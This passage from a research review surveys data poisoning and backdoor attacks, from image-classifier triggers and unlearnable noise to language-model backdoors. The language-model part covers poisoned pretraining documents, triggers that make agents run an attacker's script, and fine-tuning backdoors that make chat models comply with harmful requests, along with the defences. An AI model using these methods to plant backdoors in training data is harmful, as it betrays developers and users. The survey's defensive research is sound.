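where b is the number of images, d(x) is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and λ controls how closely s follows the true success rate.

For WaNet, the search tried different warping fields, because the attacker warped every image with the same field, although the pixel changes varied. LIRA is more surprising because its generator computes separate noise for each image, but the search looked for a single noise pattern to add to all of them. The table gives the average score of the best pattern, in percent.

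| Dataset | Clean models | LIRA, one target class | LIRA, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 75.0 | 67.8 |
| GTSRB | 10.2 | 93.4 | 59.3 |
| MNIST | 16.0 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

Models trained on image-specific triggers had therefore also learned to respond to a fixed trigger. This may be because LIRA's training does not require the noise for different images to be unrelated, so the classifier can learn any pattern the noise shares across images.

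The scores separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly on all three datasets. However, the average LIRA model scores below the standard 95% threshold on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. A user with only one model to inspect would have to choose a lower threshold without knowing what backdoored models usually score.

The evaluation covers eight attacks but not Input-Aware, which penalises similar trigger patterns and trains the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. Input-Aware would be a harder test of whether varying triggers always leave behind a fixed one.

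The search can also find triggers that nobody planted. The patches in the MNIST tests were as large as 10×10 pixels on a 28×28 image, enough to turn other digits into an 8, and patch detection was less reliable there than on the other datasets. The method may also miss a trigger unlike any of the types on its list. The search takes about a minute or less per class on one graphics card.

### Noise designed to survive

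Poisoners can include a defence in the calculation of the noise. Robust error-minimising noise, the version with an adversarially trained surrogate, does this for adversarial training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, describe it as a problem on three levels:

min over θ of Σ min over δᵢ max over rᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ + rᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The poisoner looks for noise δᵢ that keeps the loss low even after the victim adds the most harmful perturbation rᵢ during adversarial training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues write that this noise defeated adversarial training, but in tests by Liu, Zhao and Larson, a network trained adversarially on it reached 83.0% accuracy. They note that the method was meant for adversarial training with a relatively small limit on the size of rᵢ. If rᵢ can be as large as δᵢ, it can cancel the noise.

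Liu, Zhao and Larson also tried to defeat their own defence. They computed error-minimising noise through a greyscale conversion, so that it had to work without colour differences. Accuracy with greyscale conversion fell from 93.0% to 16.6%, but JPEG compression still raised it to 76.7%. When they computed the noise through both operations and the victim applied both, accuracy was 66.3%. Without any defence, this noise left accuracy at 48.9%, more than twice as high as with the original noise.

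Separable noise lost its effect entirely when it was adapted to resist compression. The adaptation enlarged its blocks to 16×16 pixels and gave all three colour channels the same value. The noise on a 32×32 image then consists of just four numbers, too few for a useful pattern, and a network trained on such images without any defence scored 93.0%.

FUSE, the method of Cai and colleagues, spreads its noise over slow and fine patterns. A generator computes the noise from the image, within 8/255, while the training procedure removes a random band of frequencies at each step. The noise that remains has to keep the surrogate's loss low. A further term rewards an even spread, measured by the entropy

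H(δ) = −Σ P(u, v) log P(u, v)

where P(u, v) is the share of the noise's energy at each frequency. The training also encourages the slow part of the perturbed image to produce the same predictions as the fine part.

A ResNet-18 trained on FUSE images reached only 10.1% accuracy when a low-pass filter was used as the defence. Accuracy with the same filter was 57.4% when the generator had been trained without random removal of frequencies. Accuracy also stayed low with D-VAE (12.2%) and adversarial training (10.8%). The adversarial training result is surprising, since the noise is no larger than 8/255 and the victim could cancel it with a change of the same size.

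Strong compression worked better. The next table shows accuracy when the victim combined JPEG with a low-pass filter.

| JPEG quality | Clean images | Error-minimising | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87.9 | 25.5 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 86.1 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| 20 | 84.4 | 80.3 | 35.2 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 54.6 |

At quality 10, the accuracy is more than five times the rate of guessing, although Cai and colleagues describe it as close to guessing over a wide range of quality settings. A pretrained network was an even better defence. When they retrained the last part of CLIP's image network on FUSE images, it reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% after training on clean images.

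DUNE, the dual-branch method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, combines fine noise with a change of colour. The fine noise moves each image towards the next class in a fixed order, much like class-targeted error-maximising noise. The colour change adds a constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, using the same three constants for every image in a class. JPEG compression preserves such uniform shifts fairly well, and greyscale conversion removes them only if they cancel in the weighted sum of the channels.

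Wang, Zhang and colleagues report lower average accuracy with DUNE than with 12 older kinds of noise under seven defences. However, only DUNE's fine noise has an L-infinity limit. Measures of visual similarity limit its colour change instead, so the total change to a pixel can be larger than in the older methods. This may explain part of DUNE's resistance to the defences.

Backdoor designers also adjust their triggers to survive defences. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a clean-label trigger made of alternating pixels. Strong JPEG compression suppresses this trigger, but a coarser version of the pattern survives milder compression.

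### Opponents who know the method

Good results against existing defences don't show that the noise would stop a victim who knows how it works. Cai and colleagues used defences designed for older noise. For three of the four older kinds of noise, their figures under adversarial training match those of Liu, Zhao and Larson to the second decimal place, so they probably took these figures from that paper instead of running a new test under identical conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues went further and designed two defences specifically against DUNE, which withstood both on four networks, but the designers of a perturbation have little incentive to find the defence that defeats it.

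Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman adapted Sleeper Agent to their defence by including the defence's friendly noise and random noise when they computed the attack's noise. The attack's success rate against the defence rose from 21.5% to about 31%. They regard the adapted attack as a failure because the difference is within the margin of error. But that margin is about nine points on each figure, so the test could hardly have detected a moderate improvement.

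The table lists defences by the perturbation they face. "Partly" means that much of the damage remained.

| Perturbation | Worked in tests | Worked partly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow colour noise, such as error-minimising | Greyscale, D-VAE, adversarial training | JPEG on larger photographs | Low-pass filter, median filter |
| Fine noise, such as class-targeted error-maximising | JPEG, adversarial training | JPEG on larger photographs | Greyscale |
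| One pixel per class | Median filter, JPEG, D-VAE | Greyscale | Adversarial training |
| Full-spectrum generated noise (FUSE) | Pretrained CLIP | JPEG at quality 10 | D-VAE, adversarial training |
| Targeted noise, gradient matching | Friendly noise, adapted adversarial training | Ordinary adversarial training | Nearest-neighbour filter |
| Fixed patch for all classes | Neural Cleanse, UNICORN, DeBackdoor | | |
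| Fixed patch for one source class | DeBackdoor | | Neural Cleanse |
| Colour filter or warp | UNICORN, DeBackdoor | Neural Cleanse on warps | Neural Cleanse on filters |
| Generated trigger (LIRA) | DeBackdoor with a suitable threshold | DeBackdoor with the standard threshold | |

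## How do the three forms carry over to text and to image generators?

A pixel value can change by one level out of 256 without anyone noticing, but text has no such small steps. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so changing a token means replacing it with a different one from the list.

A poisoner can't store a small amount of noise in text, because the training data contain only tokens. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers, and noise could in principle be added there, but the victim model looks up its own vector for "cat", which keeps changing until training ends. If the poisoner shifted a vector slightly and then replaced it with the nearest token, the result would usually be the original word, just as saving an image in whole brightness levels erases the faintest noise.

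L0 still makes sense as a measure of perturbation size for text, where it counts the changed tokens, but L-infinity doesn't. A poisoner can substitute a synonym or a character that looks the same on screen, so that a reader may miss the change but the model receives a different token.

In text, the nearest counterpart to a patch is an inserted phrase. A phrase has a pattern and a position but no opacity, so an attacker can't put a faint version in the training data and use a stronger one later, as Chen and colleagues did with a sunglasses pattern.

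Text written by a language model is the nearest counterpart to generated noise, since a network produces it from a topic, a caption or an existing text. But no bound ε limits the change. A rewrite may replace every word, and a poisoner who asks for a new document isn't perturbing an existing example.

### 250 documents

The largest test of an inserted phrase comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random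 positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

A poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase. This behaviour is harmless in a laboratory and easy to measure by perplexity:

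exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues compared the models' continuations of 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Yet in the charts that Anthropic published, the smallest model had the smallest rise, about 240, while the others ended at around 400 or more. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the share of training tokens were decisive. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

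In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step. The researchers suspect that success depends on the number of training steps that contain poison.

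The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. The backdoor here made a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Carlini and Terzis had seen the same pattern with image patches.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It includes only documents that reached the training set, and an outsider can't guarantee that theirs will. The pretraining experiments stopped before post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

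### A partial explanation

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* derives how strong a trigger must be when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. The required strength scales as π^(−1/2) in a linear model, but only as π^(−1/4) in a model that can also learn a squared feature aligned with the trigger. In the 250-document experiments, the share of poison fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. By these formulas, a drop that large would require a trigger 4.7 times as strong in the linear model, but only 2.2 times as strong in the model with the squared feature.

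The authors call this consistent with the near-constant count. It explains why a falling share of poisoned examples might matter less than expected, but not why it would stop mattering. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't include the number of poisoned examples. The experiments that support it used synthetic data and small images. Also, an inserted phrase has no obvious strength to adjust.

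### Harder behaviours

Several studies from 2026 tested behaviours closer to a real attack. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to make hidden tool calls, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. In 161 runs, no backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than Souly and colleagues' of whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Clean examples also helped the attacker by keeping the behaviour tied to the trigger. Without enough of them, the backdoor was easy to detect.

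Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean post-training to turn the models into command-line agents. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. A language model wrote the poisoned documents, varying the topic and style. Some demonstrated the behaviour in a conversation, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a manual or forum answer might.

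The prose worked much better. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command once all training was finished.

| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

With demonstrations, the largest model reached only 3.2% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations during post-training overwrite a response pattern more easily than a belief about what a situation requires.

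The file path contained a company's name, and the backdoor also worked with paths that the poisoned documents had never mentioned, so in this respect the path resembles a semantic trigger more than a patch. The comparison between the two triggers is not quite even, because the path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was placed in an unrelated task. Counting the best of 32 attempts also makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would, since a score of 10.5% is possible even if only about 0.35% of individual attempts succeed.

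These results used poison amounting to 0.1% of the training tokens, or about 500,000 documents. With the rare string and a single training run at each level, the largest model scored 20.0% at that rate, 0.8% with a tenth of the poison, and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The last two figures are about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, so the difference between them means little. But 2,500 documents had almost no effect here, although that is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish. These documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the gibberish study, so the two studies used similar amounts of poisoned text. The number of documents needed depends on the behaviour and on how much of it must survive post-training.

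### Model size and rewriting

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite effect of model size. Their poison had no trigger and praised one company over a competitor. They measured how often the model then preferred completions that favoured that company. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, this preference rose by about 19 points in both a 65-million-parameter model and a 1.3-billion-parameter one. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger one.

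One possible reason is that clean conversations rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the backdoor, whereas an opinion can affect any answer. Another difference between the experiments is that Hu and colleagues trained every size of model on the same amount of text, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more. Neither study tested models close to the size of current commercial ones.

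Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues also tested this as a defence, which resembles image purification. Rewriting removed the signal from poisons made of gibberish or repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, as one would expect if it keeps the meaning of a text and discards the exact wording.

### Poisoned captions

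Attackers can also poison image–text training data through the captions. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) left the pictures unchanged and replaced their captions. In one attack, they paired a picture of class A with many captions describing class B, so that a CLIP model would match the picture to B.

An ordinary caption for B may also describe a background that has little to do with B. "A boat on a lake" suits the class "boat" better than "a boat in a car park" does. To find the background, the method removes a few words at a time from the caption of a picture x and picks the remaining text S that maximises

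sim(E_T(S), E_I(x)) − sim(E_T(S), Z)

E_T and E_I are the text and image networks of an existing CLIP model, sim is cosine similarity, and Z is the average text vector for the class. The first term favours words that fit the picture, and the second penalises words that name the class. The method then ranks the captions by how close their backgrounds are to Z. A decoder writes new captions from the top-ranked ones, using features of the matching pictures. A final step keeps the new captions that overlap least.

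The victim was a new CLIP model trained on a million pairs. The attack used 35 captions for each of 24 target pictures and succeeded for 23 of them, compared with 15 for an earlier method. Removing either the ranking or the decoder reduced the number to 20 or 21, but 24 pictures are too few to tell which part mattered more.

Yao and colleagues also used this method to create backdoors. They paired pictures of boats with captions about other things and added a trigger to the captions, either a rare word or a polite sentence, so that a search query with the trigger would return boats. The patch attack by Carlini and Terzis put the trigger in the picture instead. The table gives success rates, measured as the percentage of searches in which the target class came first.

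| Defence | Single picture | Rare word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 |
| RoCLIP | 70.8 | 48.2 | 91.2 |
| CleanCLIP | 75.0 | 90.7 | 86.6 |
| SafeCLIP | 64.2 | 29.7 | 61.0 |

RoCLIP matches pictures with similar captions from a pool instead of their own captions, SafeCLIP separates out suspicious picture-caption pairs during training, and CleanCLIP retrains the finished model on clean pairs. Only SafeCLIP had much effect against the sentence.

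A filter for odd language would probably miss the new captions, because their perplexity was 409, lower than the original web captions' 755. But the captions don't match their pictures, which makes them closer to false labels than to clean-label noise. Yao and colleagues suggest checking whether a picture shows what its caption mentions. The victim model was also weak, with about 33% accuracy on clean pictures before the attack.

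### Glaze and Nightshade

Small additive noise carries over to image generators because their training pictures still consist of pixels. Most of the work concerns latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. In these models, an encoder E compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and the model learns to remove noise from latents using a text description.

Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, use noise that resembles feature collision. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, class Glaze as an encoder attack, which has the general form

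min over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_g)‖², with a limit on δ

In Glaze, x is an artist's picture and x_g is a version of it in a different style. People still see the artist's style in the perturbed picture, but its latent is closer to the other style. A model that trains on such pictures under the artist's name should therefore learn the wrong style.

Nightshade applies the idea to a concept, whereas the dog-and-fish attack targeted a single test image. Nightshade might take a correctly captioned picture of a dog and move its features towards those of a cat. After training on enough such pictures, the model begins to draw something catlike when asked for a dog. Glaze is meant to protect one artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to make unauthorised training costly by damaging the images a word produces for every user.

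### Poisoned textual inversion

Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new object from a handful of pictures. It leaves the generator unchanged and trains only the vector for one new word. At noise level t, the latent z₀ becomes

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

where n is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1,000. The new vector v has to help the generator ĝ predict n:

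min over v of E‖ĝ(z_t, t, v) − n‖²

Many protective perturbations do the opposite and choose δ to raise this loss, like error-maximising noise for classifiers.

Styborski and colleagues examined the noise levels at which these perturbations act. At t = 0, the latent contains no noise and so no information about n, and the generator's best prediction is zero regardless of the text. At the highest noise level, the latent is all noise, and the generator only has to output it unchanged. In both cases the vector v receives almost no gradient. Most learning therefore happens at low to middle noise levels, and since the poisoner optimises the same loss, most of the poison acts there too.

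The poison spreads over the whole picture, because the loss adds up errors across the picture and an L-infinity limit allows every pixel to change. In their experiments, training on clean pictures mainly reduced the loss on the object, while training on poisoned ones reduced it equally on the object and the background, which suggests that training was encoding irrelevant patterns in the new word.

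Their defence, based on these findings, compresses the pictures with JPEG at quality 25, trains only at higher noise levels, and computes the loss only on and just around the object. The table shows how closely the generated pictures resembled the clean originals, with higher scores being better. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 101 objects.

| Defence | Clean pictures | Average over six poisons | Encoder attack |
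|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| JPEG | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| High noise levels | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Loss on the object | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| JPEG and high noise levels | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Restricting the noise levels barely helped on its own but helped a good deal after compression. The three steps together brought the results back to the level of clean pictures. Regenerating the pictures with a diffusion model, a slower and more popular defence, left the average at 0.19.

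These results are discouraging for people who want to protect their pictures, but they don't show how well Glaze would withstand the new defence, because it was not among the six poisons. Textual inversion also trains a single vector on a few pictures, while Nightshade targets the training of the generator itself. The poisons' designers also had no chance to adapt them to the defence.

### A generator that poisons a generator

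*VagueGAN* (Faisal and Jhuma, 2025) uses a perturbation generator against an image generator. The perturbation generator takes a picture and a random code of 32 numbers, and outputs noise of up to about 10/255. During training, a GAN receives the perturbed picture 30% of the time and the clean one otherwise. The perturbation generator is trained to influence the part of the GAN that classifies pictures as real or generated, while other terms in the training objective keep the noise inconspicuous.

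The evidence for a backdoor is weak. To test for one, Faisal and Jhuma put a square patch in the corner of the input picture. The same corner of the output changed by 0.0236 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about three brightness levels. The GAN takes a picture as input, so even an unpoisoned GAN might pass on part of a patch, and they report no comparison with one. The training procedure they describe also never uses the patch, so it is unclear how the model could have learned it as a trigger.

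A standard detection method flagged a tenth of the samples and found 10.5% of the poisoned ones, which is about what random flagging would achieve. The poison may be well hidden, or it may have had little effect.

Faisal and Jhuma also passed the GAN's output to Stable Diffusion as an outline to follow, and reported that the poisoned pictures often looked better than the clean ones. But they used a different method to extract the outlines for the poisoned pictures, which could explain the difference. The main results come from a single training picture, so they are weak evidence about generated noise in general.

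### Which classifier results carry over

In text, as in images, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data, at least for simple backdoors. This is the clearest result to carry over from images to text. Feature collision and error-maximising noise also carry over to image generators, where they are still vulnerable to JPEG compression.

Much less is known about availability attacks on text. The attacks in the language-model studies covered here planted backdoors or opinions, and none was meant to make a collection of texts useless for training. So it is unknown whether a small share of clean text would restore the model's performance, as clean images do for classifiers.

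The advantage of label-aware noise generators is also untested for image generators, since VagueGAN receives no label and was not compared with noise made separately for each image. None of these studies compared an inserted phrase with a full rewrite while keeping the behaviour and the amount of poisoned text the same. Hu and colleagues came closest, but a language model wrote both their demonstrations and their prose.
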